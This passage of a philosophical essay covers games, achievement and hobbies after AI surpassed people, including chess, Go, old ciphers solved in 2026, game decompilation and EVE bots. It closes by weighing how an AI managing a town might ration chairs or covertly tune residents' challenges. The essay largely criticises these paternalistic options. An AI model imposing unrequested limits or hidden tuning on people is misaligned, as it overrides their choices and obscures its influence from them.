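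The button may take away less of the doctor's achievement than Hurka thought. If two equally good surgeons are on call, the one who operates has still saved the patient, even though the other would have. By the same reasoning, a doctor who cures someone by hand when the button could have done it has really cured them. Hurka could reply that one of the surgeons had to operate, whereas nobody needed the doctor to do anything. The patient could also object that it was unfair to make them wait, or run any extra risk, for the sake of the doctor's achievement.

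On Hurka's view, a goal loses part of its worth when a machine could achieve it at once. If a machine could cure a patient instantly, a doctor's cure would still be just as good for the patient. The doctor's achievement would lose the value of making a difference but keep the value of being difficult. The doctor's experience might not change at all, unless knowing about the machine spoiled it.

In his half of *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas argued that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, the button matters much less, because people can play just as well with it there. His view also better fits the three friends who played group ironman while watching videos, since their evenings together may have been good even though they did little that was difficult. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that counts both play and achievement, which seems sensible given how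 differently people play.

### Living beside something stronger

Unlike Hurka's button, which somebody has to press, a machine that acts on its own could take over what people are doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, considered this possibility in a series of essays he completed in 2009. He called their subject fun theory, which Perpetual Canon (2018) describes as his attempt to work out our ideal vision of the future.

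Yudkowsky thought that a good future would contain challenges, since people who like video games want better challenges rather than none. He also valued living by one's own strength, as hunter-gatherers did when they made their own bows and baskets. Most people now depend on things they could neither make nor explain. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machines called Minds run a society of plenty. Yudkowsky objected that the Minds had become the main characters and the humans had lost control of their own destiny.

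His reasoning about the Minds depends on two premises. The first is that a life is good partly because the person's own choices affect how important things turn out. The second is that if a far stronger being handles everything important, people's choices no longer have that effect, however kind the being is. It follows that a future of plenty can harm people by taking away their central role in shaping their own lives.

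Yudkowsky feared harm from a being that would take part in everything, including running people's households. One could object that most people already live alongside others who are more skilled or more powerful. A club chess player isn't harmed because grandmasters exist, and few of us have ever decided anything important for a whole society. But grandmasters don't make the club player's moves, and people can still run their own households while somebody else runs the country.

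The operator of an online world is more powerful than the players within that world. CCP could build every ship in EVE and win every war, but it mostly leaves those things to the players, and they treat the wars as their own. A stronger being therefore needn't make people feel like minor characters, provided that it stays out of the contest. But feeling like the main character doesn't give players control over the game, and they found out during the ore shortage how much of it CCP could change.

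### Scores inside and outside games

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, distinguishes playing in order to win from what he calls striving play, in which people take on the goal of winning because they want the struggle. One of his examples is Twister, a party game in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. The fall is the funniest part, but only if the person was trying to stay up, so players have to try to win even though they may enjoy the game most when they lose.

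A machine that delivered the win at once would be useless to a striving player, and it might not satisfy a player who values winning itself either. In a talk that Mitchell describes, Suits imagined a football team that kills every opposing team as soon as it appears. The team can then score whenever it likes, but it isn't playing football and so can't win at it, which would satisfy only someone who wanted the prize money.

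Nguyen thinks much of the value of striving play comes from aesthetic experience, such as experiencing the grace of one's own movement on a rock face. Hurka (2022) agrees that striving play offers such worthwhile experiences, but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. The experience machine is a problem for Nguyen's view because it could give someone lying in a tank the feeling of climbing gracefully. He could reply that climbers care about actually moving gracefully, but then the value no longer lies only in the experience, and his view is closer to Hurka's.

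His book *The Score*, published in January 2026, deals with scores outside games, such as step counts and points for learning a language. They can lead to what he calls value capture:

1. People begin with values that are rich, subtle and still developing.
2. An institution or an app offers a simple score that stands for part of such a value.
3. The score is clear and everyone else uses it, so people start to pursue it in place of the value.
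4. They then do worse by the standards they began with.

It happened to Nguyen himself, according to 99% Invisible's *The Score*. Everyone around him talked in terms of philosophy journal rankings, and although nobody told him to care about them, he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. He got so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left philosophy after ten years, but he went back to following his curiosity instead. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Score*, the book contrasts the rankings with rock climbing, where a friend told him to savour the movement.

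Climbers keep score by rating routes by difficulty. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Score*, Nguyen argues that scores in games encourage creative ways of playing, while scores in institutions lead to rigid policies and distorted values. One reason is that players can usually stop caring about the score when the game ends, whereas academics can't so easily ignore rankings that may affect who gets a job.

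Scores don't always make values worse. Someone with a vague wish to be healthier may do better with a daily step count, and may come to enjoy walking. Nguyen's argument is stronger when the score was designed for someone else's purposes. For example, a university may need to compare hundreds of philosophers, but a philosopher deciding what to think about next doesn't.

Value capture can also happen inside a game that never ends. Some of the Ultima Online crafters who sewed unwanted shirts for skill points may have loved tailoring, and others may have forgotten why they started. Both groups would log in every night and defend their points if the operator threatened them, so we can't tell from their choices whose time was well spent. The players who used macros to do the sewing are easier to judge, since they collected the points without doing the activity.

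### Virtual worlds and artificial purposes

Danaher had planned a more hopeful case before he replied to Yorke. In an outline in Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), he predicted that automation would increase unemployment and cause a crisis of meaning. He thought it threatened sources of meaning other than work, though he didn't regret the loss of the jobs, since many people dislike theirs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argued that a world without work could still be a good one.

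His argument for a virtual utopia starts from the premise that people need room to act and develop even when nobody needs their labour. Games and virtual worlds can provide this, and they can provide many utopias at once, so people with different ideas of a good life don't have to agree on one. He concluded that humanity should aim for a virtual utopia. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* adds that he expected it to be stable and to keep a meaningful connection with the real world.

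Player economies support Danaher against the worry that a life of games amounts to moving into Nozick's experience machine, because they show that virtual outcomes can come with real achievements and real company. Someone in the machine only believes that other people are there, whereas the members of an EVE alliance really are other people. A player who persuades two hundred people to turn up at four in the morning has really led them, even though the ships exist only as data. The friendships in Second Life were also real.

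They give less support to his hope of stability, since online worlds can close, as Glitch did. The stability of a virtual utopia depends on whoever runs the servers, and people who had moved most of their lives into one would have more to lose than a subscriber does today.

Bostrom goes further than Danaher in *Deep Utopia* (2024). If AI makes human labour unnecessary, people can still raise children, keep fit or learn things for good reasons. Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy and considers it a relatively superficial problem, since schools could prepare children for leisure instead of jobs. Redundancy is deep when effort serves no practical purpose even in leisure, for example because a pill could keep people fit without exercise. He calls this condition post-instrumental. The Independent reports that he also considers implants that would give people pleasure or satisfaction without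 their having to move. People in Suits's Utopia still needed games to escape boredom, but such an implant could remove that need too.

The writer Calum Chace finds the premise implausible, because every challenge that people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a critic who complains that Bostrom surveys the possible answers about purpose without making specific predictions. A survey may be all that anyone can honestly offer about a condition this remote. But one of the answers, that people might create artificial purposes by giving themselves a handicap or making an agreement with others, is useful well before that condition arrives.

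A handicap changes the goal from getting a result to getting it through one's own effort. A machine can put someone on top of a mountain, but they won't have climbed it. Similarly, the operator of Old School RuneScape could give an ironman every item in the game, but the player wouldn't have earned them. If an effort has a purpose whenever it is necessary for a goal, then these efforts have a purpose and will keep it however much machines improve.

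The purpose is real, but the goal may not be worth much. Someone could decide to count every blade of grass on a lawn by hand, and no machine could do that for them either. A handicap makes effort necessary without making the goal valuable, so explaining why the effort is worthwhile still requires Hurka's appeal to difficulty, Tasioulas's to play or Nguyen's to grace. The person can also drop the goal when it becomes tiresome. If human nature were fully malleable, as Bostrom imagines, they could even remove their wish to pursue it, and it is hard to say what they would have lost.

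An agreement is harder to drop. If four people promise to learn a string quartet together, the cellist has a reason to practise even on a lazy evening, because skipping practice would let the other three down. A machine could play the cello part better, but that wouldn't fulfil the cellist's promise. The four could still agree to release one another, but their purpose is real, just as a marriage is real even though the couple could divorce.

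The utopians' ban on computers was a handicap adopted by agreement, and it made carpentry necessary again. If everyone accepted the ban, they had a real purpose, though building was slower. Anyone who hadn't agreed and needed a house that winter would have slept in the cold so that the carpenters could have a purpose.

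## Hobbies after machines surpass people, 1997 to 2026

Competitive chess also bans computers, though much more narrowly than Suits's utopians did. Anyone may own a chess program, study with it and play against it. The ban applies only during games between people.

### Chess and Go after the champions lost

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. Within about ten years, programs on ordinary computers were also beating the best players. People kept playing. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million registered members at the end of 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are dormant or duplicates. Lichess, a free site run by a French charity, publishes the games played there, and in recent years its players have completed roughly 90 million or more rated games a month.

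The pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* brought many of the newcomers to chess, so the boom can't be credited to the machines. But these people took up the game knowing that a free program on their phone could beat any human player.

Deep Blue barely changed the standing of most chess players. A club player ranked 50,000th in the world would have dropped only to 50,001st. The machine mattered far more to the few who could reasonably hope to be the best.

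Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional player of the board game Go, lost four games to one to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the association that runs professional Go in South Korea, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game, and that people had lost much of the awe they once felt for originality.

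Hirsch would have understood a player who quits because he can't reach the top, but the complaint about originality concerns what is left for people to find. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues give some reason to doubt that complaint in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. If the program's choice would have given a player a 52 per cent chance of winning and the actual move gave 47 per cent, they scored the move as a loss of 5 percentage points.

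By this measure, professionals played markedly better after programs overtook them. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better. This is good evidence that human play did not stagnate, but weaker evidence of human originality, because a move that is new to the record of human games may be one the player learned from a program. A program also rated the quality of play, so players who learn to imitate programs will score well.

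The effect of programs on popularity is harder to judge for Go than for chess. Leisure surveys in Japan had shown the number of Go players falling for years before AlphaGo, so any later fall can't simply be attributed to the program.

### Keeping computers out of the game

An online chess player who secretly copies a program's moves spoils the game for their opponent, who wanted to play a person. Chess sites look for this by comparing a player's moves with those a strong program would choose. Good players often find the program's move unaided, so the comparison has to allow for the player's skill.

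Suppose honest players of a certain strength match the program in half of all difficult positions. Over 200 such positions, one of these players should match it about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. Matching it 125 times is about 3.5 standard deviations above average, and an honest player would do that well only about once in 4,000 tries. But a site that checked 100,000 honest players would expect about 25 of them to score that high, so investigators also need other evidence, such as a player spending eight seconds on every move, whether it is obvious or very hard.

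Occasional help from a program is much harder to catch. A grandmaster might need it only once, at the move that decides the game, and one extra move in 200 that matches the program's choice doesn't prove cheating, so tournament organisers search players for devices. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in the toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg, and the international chess federation took away his title and banned him for six years. In 2020 South Korea's Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using a program in an online match.

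Cheating detection is imperfect, and honest players sometimes come under suspicion. Detection matters most to people who play strangers for money or rank. Two friends playing on a park bench can agree not to use their phones.

### The ciphers of autumn 2026

People who solve historical ciphers can't protect their hobby by agreeing not to use AI, because a stranger may use it and publish the answer first. Only one person can be the first to read a letter that no one has been able to decipher since 1809, whereas chess players can start a new game the next day.

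Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Until recently, people worked through it slowly. *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), a post on his blog Cryptiana, describes how Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher in a 1574 letter from the French ambassador to Denmark. The enciphered passage may have been too short to solve by analysis, but Ryabov found a 1578 letter from the same ambassador with the solution written in the margin and worked from that.

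AI didn't look like much of a threat at the time. That same month Tomokiyo described a cipher from a Japanese television series, which numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and uses those numbers as powers of the prime numbers in order. The letters of ENIGMA are 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1, so the word becomes

2⁵ × 3¹⁴ × 5⁹ × 7⁷ × 11¹³ × 13¹

Multiplied out, this is a 36-digit number. It is decoded by factoring it into primes and converting the exponents into letters. According to Cryptiana's *Factor Exponent Cipher (from TV Series "Hard Nuts")* (2026), AI failed at this simple task.

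Seven months later GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, was solving ciphers that people had failed to solve for decades. On 17 September, *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reported a solution to a set of German messages from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. The cipher arranges letters and digits in a six-by-six grid, labels both the rows and the columns A, D, F, G, V and X, and replaces each character with its row and column labels.

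The person's part in solving a puzzle could be very small. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how the model broke a message encrypted with the Enigma, Germany's wartime cipher machine. A user had only asked it to try to break any of the unbroken messages on a website. The model chose the most promising one and guessed that the text contained the place name Rosenow, repeated. It then wrote software that simulated the Enigma and the machine wartime codebreakers had used against it, and found the key. The user left even the choice of message to the model, although choosing a puzzle is often part of the fun.

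In other cases the person did more. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) describes how Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, set out to decipher five messages that Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, had sent in February 1944. In the US Coast Guard's archives, Bozbulut found a message resembling one of the five. Working with AI models, he compared the texts and worked out that the key came from a Dutch prayer book of 1893. That key deciphered all five messages. Klaus Schmeh, a German cryptologist who had worked on the puzzle for years, wrote up the solution on his blog.

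By mid-October, people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list in about a month, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Tomokiyo was excited to see old problems solved but had mixed feelings about how easily AI seemed to solve them. A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless."

Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours. Church spent some evenings on the problem and needed to learn very little about codebreaking, but he still felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" at the result. His reaction suggests that the pleasure of solving a cipher doesn't come only from the work.

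Church probably took nothing away from anyone, since the letter had been ignored in an online archive. He pointed out that historians have more important problems and that many such ciphers go unattended. But the same tools that let a newcomer enjoy a discovery in a week also used up discoveries that other people had been working towards for years. Nobody has counted how many people have gained or lost discoveries this way, and the newcomers' excitement may not last beyond their second or third solution.

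### The end of decomp.dev's index

Volunteers who decompile old video games also complained that autumn, but about something different. Decompiling a game means turning the finished program back into readable source code. In the strictest kind, matching decompilation, the volunteer writes code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original. *decomp dev*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, explains that volunteers write all of this code from scratch.

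A hobbyist called Encounter started decomp.dev in 2024 to bring these projects together. The site showed each project's progress on a bar, which was meant to keep people working. In a game with 5,000 functions of equal size, finishing one in an evening would move the bar by 0.02 per cent. A medium-sized game could take several active volunteers years.

Early AI help suited some hobbyists well. In December 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote about a hobbyist named Chris who was decompiling Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 game, and had greatly sped up his project with an AI coding agent. A good match had to produce the right bytes and also look like code that a programmer of that era might plausibly have written. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a similar project for a much-loved Game Boy Advance game from 2001, which reached 51 per cent with the help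 of an AI agent and two other people. The agent also found a joke that the game's makers had hidden in it 25 years earlier. For some players, finding that joke themselves would have been one of the best moments of the project.

On 15 October 2026 Encounter announced that decomp.dev was winding down. Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) that the latest models had made decompiling trivial and that Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects people were leading. The progress bars, once a fun way to stay motivated, had turned the hobby into "a hollow numbers game".

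The closure was only partial, though headlines implied more. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* notes that Encounter switched off the main index and stopped accepting new projects, but the site kept tracking existing ones. Encounter didn't want to ban projects that used AI and, running a site with hundreds of projects alone, had neither the energy nor the wish to set and enforce a standard for good decompilations.

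According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter also denied that AI itself was the main problem. The complaint was about people who copied unfinished projects, had AI "finish" them and gave little or nothing back to the volunteers who had done the earlier work. Others rushed out barely working PC versions, known as ports, from code they had no part in writing. Encounter said that decompilation was primarily for research, and that its communities wanted to understand how the games they loved worked.

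Some of this tension predates the newest models. A user on Tildes said that people tended to confuse decompilations with ports, although fewer than half of the finished decompilations had led to a port, and that some projects stayed off decomp.dev to avoid the attention.

When a stranger finished the decompilation with AI, the volunteers seem to have lost a project they were finishing together, which neither the code nor an understanding of it could replace. The stranger does resemble someone who solves another person's cipher, since the result is out before others get there, but the volunteers could still have studied the game's code by hand if they had only wanted to understand it. Group ironman players keep their shared project by refusing goods from anyone outside the group. An open-source project invites everyone in, so it has little defence against a helper who doesn't care about the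 group.

### Solving what somebody has already solved

Many people happily solve puzzles with known answers. Every crossword has a solution before anyone starts it, and thousands of people have climbed Everest since Tenzing Norgay and Edmund Hillary first did in 1953. These cases are a problem for the simple prediction that hobbies based on repeatable contests will survive machines and those based on first discoveries won't, although chess and the ciphers fit it.

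Codebreakers also set each other puzzles. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a hobbyist website, has run an Enigma Challenge since 2006, with messages prepared by its organisers. By 24 July 2026, 370 people from 46 countries had solved 2,512 of them, about seven each. Solvers need no expert knowledge, and the site lists them in a Table of Honor. In February Tomokiyo made up a cipher and challenged his readers to break it, partly because he doubted that anyone could. Matthew Brown broke it within a week by testing long words from a dictionary and then extending the fragments by hand.

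These examples all come from before the autumn, when AI became good enough to do the same work in hours. The organisers of the Table of Honor may now have to police it as chess sites police their games, or trust people. But the challenges do show that people were attracted by more than being first in the world.

It may help to write the value of a puzzle to one person as

V = pD + P

where D is the value of being first in the world, p is the chance of managing it, and P is everything else, such as learning, absorption and company. Take two solvers who start with an even chance of being first:

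| | D | P | V when p = 0.5 | V when p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4.16 |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7.04 |

Before AI, Ada and Ben valued the hobby equally, and someone counting their hours would have seen no difference between them. If another pastime is worth 6 to each of them, Ada now leaves and Ben stays. Whether someone keeps a hobby therefore depends as much on the person as on the hobby. Lee left a game that he could have played afresh every day, perhaps because so much of its value to him came from being the best or finding something new.

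The formula probably overstates how safe Ben is, because P may fall as well. Ben may find it hard to spend a month on a message that a model could read within hours. Chess players seem to have got used to machines being better than they are. People even still play checkers, though computer scientists proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. But chess and checkers players only need to beat each other, while a solver working alone has no opponent and may have to get all the satisfaction from the solving itself.

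Teaching is one way to make old work new. In *Show HN*, jackpriceburns presented Decomp Academy, a set of interactive lessons on decompiling GameCube games, after learning the skill from scratch on a childhood favourite. A beginner who matches a function for the first time gains the skill even if somebody else matched it years ago. The lessons are a counterexample only if people still want them now that AI can do the exercises, and interest in one forum post isn't enough evidence to tell.

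### What hobbyists turned to

Some of the work left for people is checking. At the end of August a tester at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, described how Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 had produced a solution to a cipher about 370 years old. The tester had spent months trying other models. This time the instructions included encouragement and a warning to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers.

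The cipher came from a book printed in 1652, so its solution could depend on the exact pages. Readers on the blog Schneier on Security began comparing physical copies, which was painstaking and required someone to ask a librarian. One reader reported that Glasgow's copy was complete and that the supplied scans showed continuous page numbers. A missing or duplicated page in that copy therefore couldn't explain why the solution shifted by one page after a certain point. The reader still questioned whether the proposed rule gave the claimed text at every position.

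Tomokiyo had also always wanted to learn how French diplomats kept their secrets. The ambassador whose cipher Ryabov reconstructed had served in Denmark from 1548 to 1589, and Tomokiyo wanted to compare the ciphers from that long career, a task that only begins with solving a letter. He also told The Straits Times that some ciphers might stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material for AI to use. Finding such material in archives, as Ryabov and Bozbulut did, could become a larger part of the hobby.

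Lee Sedol has since designed board games, which is close to what Suits recommended. People have at least a few years to discover how to play a new game well.

This evidence doesn't show what most of the disappointed solvers did next. The ciphers were solved less than three months ago, and people who give up a hobby rarely write about it. Someone who had spent 20 years on ciphers, with the skills, friends and reputation that Stebbins associates with serious leisure, can't move all of that to another pursuit in a few months.

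### Machine players in a shared economy

EVE is less safe from machines than chess because its players share a market. They can fight another battle or start another business whenever they like, but a machine that mines ore changes the price even for players who never encounter it.

Suppose 1,000 players each mine for two hours a day, a total of 2,000 hours. Then 100 bots join them, mining just as fast for 23 hours a day, which adds 2,300 hours. If buyers spend the same total on ore as before, the price falls by about 53 per cent, and so do each player's earnings from mining. Removing 80 of the bots would leave the price about 19 per cent below its original level.

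Bots topped the complaints in EVE Online's 2020 player survey. The game's operator thought this was partly because bots are the most visible form of cheating. Players also complained about "0.01 ISKing", undercutting a rival's price by the smallest possible amount. This rewards whoever checks the market most often, and a program can check it all night.

The company said it had cut both the number of suspected botters and the wealth they generated by 80 per cent in a year. It kept its methods secret, so outsiders couldn't check the figure. Players had helped by reporting suspicious characters, and the company emailed to thank them whenever a report led to a ban. It also said it banned nobody on the basis of reports alone.

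Ordinary bots repeat a routine that investigators can look for. An AI agent that can read the market, answer a message and change its plans would be harder to tell from a person. The effect of such agents on game economies in 2026 is hard to measure, because anyone who admits to running one risks losing the account. The fall in EVE's mineral prices in the year to January 2026 is poor evidence of AI miners, since changes to the game had also encouraged people to mine more.

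Google DeepMind is using EVE to study long-term planning, lasting memory, continual learning and dealings among many agents (Scarr, 2026, *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*). These also make the game hard for machines. SIMA 2, an agent that DeepMind built to play in virtual worlds, still has a fairly short memory of its interactions because it has to respond quickly, while an EVE alliance may depend on a favour from three years ago.

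If agents learn to manage that, players will have to decide which roles they want people to fill. Many might welcome a program that hauls ore, a job few would miss, but object to one that leads the fleet. EVE's operator could label machine players or give them a separate galaxy, just as chess programs have their own tournaments. Labels would help players who want human company, but the machines could still drive down the price of ore.

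## Whether an AI that provides everything should protect limits and contests

An AI that can lead a fleet in EVE might one day run the whole game world. An AI manager is an AI system that supplies goods and sets or enforces rules in an environment where basic needs are met. No AI manager runs a real town yet, but game operators already have many of the same powers.

Imagine a town of 1,000 people whose AI manager makes any piece of furniture on request, for free. Some residents miss having a use for their hands. The manager could respond in four ways:

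1. It could ration chairs, so that everyone has a reason to take up carpentry.
2. It could give each resident a project that is just hard enough for them.
3. It could set fixed rules about wood and workshops, and leave the results to the residents.
4. It could keep giving out chairs, and help any residents who want to form a club that refuses them.

Game operators, researchers and AI companies have tried parts of each.

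### Rationing chairs

Rationing may be worth keeping because it gives people a reason to deal with one another. In his University of Sydney essay, Lehdonvirta argued that the main purpose of a game's economy is to hold its players together, and that designers often give up efficiency for this. For example, they like buyers and sellers to meet and haggle. He thought rich countries could learn from them. If an AI that could provide everything let chairs run short, residents would go to a carpenter for them.

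Players don't always want to deal with sellers in person. In EverQuest, they once had to stand in a crowd and shout their prices. Castronova (2004) recalls in *The Right to Play* that many found this cumbersome, and that in 2002 the operator added a zone where automatic sellers offered goods at fixed prices. The zone was very popular. It saved each player time, so players would have used it even if they all missed the old crowd. Probably the best reason to impose a shortage is that it can stop people from giving up, one by one, something they value as a group.

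But it also binds people who never valued the crowd. A resident with a bad back has to sit on the floor until somebody finishes a chair. No single level of shortage suits everyone, because people differ in how much difficulty they like. Everybody also knows the manager could end the shortage at any time. EVE's players protested when their operator made ore scarce, and unlike the residents, they could cancel their subscriptions. The manager would also have to decide when residents had enough purpose in their lives, which nobody knows how to measure.

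### Tuning each person's challenges

A manager could adjust the difficulty for each resident rather than set a single level for everyone. Some games already do this, using a technique called dynamic difficulty. Resident Evil 4, a horror game from 2005, quietly makes its enemies less aggressive when a player is struggling. In a contest between people, the operator can adjust the difficulty by choosing who plays whom.

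Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a fair match. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, questioned this with data from a popular game made by Electronic Arts, a large American company where several of them worked. They counted how many players stopped for a week after different runs of results:

| Last three results | Share who then stopped for a week |
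|---|---|
| Two losses, then a win | about 2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Two wins, then a loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Their system, engagement-optimised matchmaking, estimates how likely each possible pair of players is to stop:

risk of a pair = Σ Pr(result) × (first player's risk after it + second player's risk after it)

The system then pairs players so that the total risk is as low as possible. Suppose Carla has just lost twice and Dev has just won twice, and there are no draws. If Carla wins their match, their risks add up to 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6 percentage points. If Dev wins, they add up to 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8. The average total is 8.2 for a fair match and about 7.7 for one that Carla has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Minimizing the total risk therefore favours matching Dev with an opponent who will probably beat him.

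Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, their system kept about 0.7 per cent more of them per round than matching by skill did. With 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer. They calculated that the gain would grow to 15 per cent over 20 rounds, since 1.007²⁰ is about 1.15. The same model helped choose the pairs and determined who left, so the researchers assumed that its predictions about players were accurate. They also counted players as lost after eight hours without a match, even if they had only stopped to sleep.

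The choice of goal matters more than these technical problems. Chen and colleagues suggested applying the same method to online tutoring, and they pointed out that an operator could also use it to maximise playing time or spending. A manager could likewise choose projects that kept residents at their workbenches, and nobody could tell from their hours there whether they were fulfilled or hooked. This would be what Nguyen calls value capture, because the manager would be pursuing the wrong score on everybody's behalf.

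Tuning can go wrong even when the manager means well. In *Free to Optimize*, one of his essays on fun theory, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. That looks like very little help, but the AI would have given you the whole million if you had stayed in bed. He compares it with an AI that gives you a million regardless:

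| | You work | You stay in bed | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet it leaves you more control over how things turn out. But you can't tell from the $250 alone which situation you are in. If the AI would have given you exactly $250 regardless of what you did, then how things turned out depended almost entirely on your work.

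Matchmaking can break the link between effort and result in the same way. If the manager arranges for Dev to win half his matches, practice can't raise his share of wins. Ordinary matching by skill has this effect too, but a chess player can see their rating rise as they improve. Hidden tuning removes that evidence. A resident who asks for a harder project and knows how the manager changed it has much less to complain about.

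### Rules that stay put

Yudkowsky himself suggested improving the world's background rules rather than steering individual lives. He took the idea from courts, which follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, he wrote, because people understand that it doesn't adapt to individuals. They learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. His summary in *31 Laws of Fun* adds that the rules could be the same for everyone. In the town, each household might get a fixed allowance of wood, which the manager would never secretly top up.

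Somebody still has to choose the rules, and researchers have tried giving that job to AI. *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020) simulated a small economy in which AI agents gathered materials, traded and built houses. Another AI learned to set their taxes by trying different rates and seeing how the agents responded. Compared with no taxes, its taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. Together, these changes would raise one measure of success, equality multiplied by productivity, by about 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

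A second paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (2021), compared the learned taxes with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. On the same measure, the learned taxes did over 12 per cent better in a world with four agents and 8.6 per cent better with ten. The best tax rates varied between simulated worlds. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applied the framework to pandemic policy, called itself a proof of concept and did not endorse using its policies. *TaxAgent* (2025), also in simulation, used a language model to set taxes and reported that it too beat Saez's formula.

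In these experiments, people chose the goal and the AI searched for rules to achieve it. If an AI maximises equality times productivity, its goal doesn't include whether anyone still enjoys carpentry. If it also keeps changing the taxes as people adapt, residents lose the main advantage of fixed rules, which is being able to plan around them.

But fixed rules can be wrong from the start. If Ultima Online's designers had promised never to change their closed resource loop, the sheep would not have come back. Yudkowsky also wanted rules that people could understand, and complained that nobody can know all the laws of a modern country. One commenter replied that good rules for human life may need to be too complicated for people to understand. If so, people could end up in a world that an alien mind effectively controls, even though it never interferes with any individual.

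Equal rules don't guarantee a decent life either. A carpenter who loses a hand needs more than the standard allowance of wood. The rules can promise help in advance, but the manager then has to judge who qualifies, which brings back some individual treatment.

### Free chairs and a club that refuses them

Under the last policy, the manager still supplies chairs to anyone who asks, including the carpenter with one hand. It also helps residents who would rather make their own. These residents may need help because a limit can be hard to keep alone, even when many people value it.

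Castronova made this argument about online worlds. He thought a world's status as a game is a commons, like a pasture that farmers share and gradually overgraze. A basketball player who ignores the rules gets thrown out or ends the game, so cheating openly gains nothing. But someone who buys game gold with dollars can usually keep playing and is better off. Each purchase brings the game a little closer to the ordinary economy, until players can no longer escape that economy by playing.

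Castronova proposed a legal right to play, modelled on the legal status of companies. About 400 years ago, governments began to treat companies as fictional persons. If a ship belonging to Smith's company sinks, the company's lenders can't take Smith's house, so people are more willing to invest. Castronova wanted a similar law to create fictional places, a process he called "interration". Worlds with a charter would be closed, and outside courts could intervene in them only where the new law allowed it. In an open world, which would have no charter, a magic wand would count as ordinary property and be taxed accordingly.

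In return, the owners of a closed world would have to keep its economy separate from the one outside, so players could not regularly sell gold for dollars. Castronova accepted that this might require a ban on valuable gifts, since a sale on eBay looks like a gift inside the game. Owners might also have to keep reliable records of who their users were.

A charter for the carpenters could say that members make their own chairs and that the manager won't help. But it would give a lot of power to whoever ran the club. In Castronova's closed worlds, owners would decide how to settle their disputes with users. That may be tolerable in a game, but it would be alarming in a place where people live.

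### Study modes

AI assistants already offer limits that a person can choose. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a setting in which ChatGPT gives hints and asks guiding questions instead of just providing the answer. At launch, users could turn it on or off during a conversation. Google has a similar mode, Guided Learning, and Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that the company was bringing it to Search and Google Classroom.

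Such a limit is easy to get around. In informal tests of the learning modes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, *TeachLM* (2025) found that OpenAI's still seemed to give away answers with little prompting. Even a mode that never gave away answers would do little for a student who could switch it off at the first hard question.

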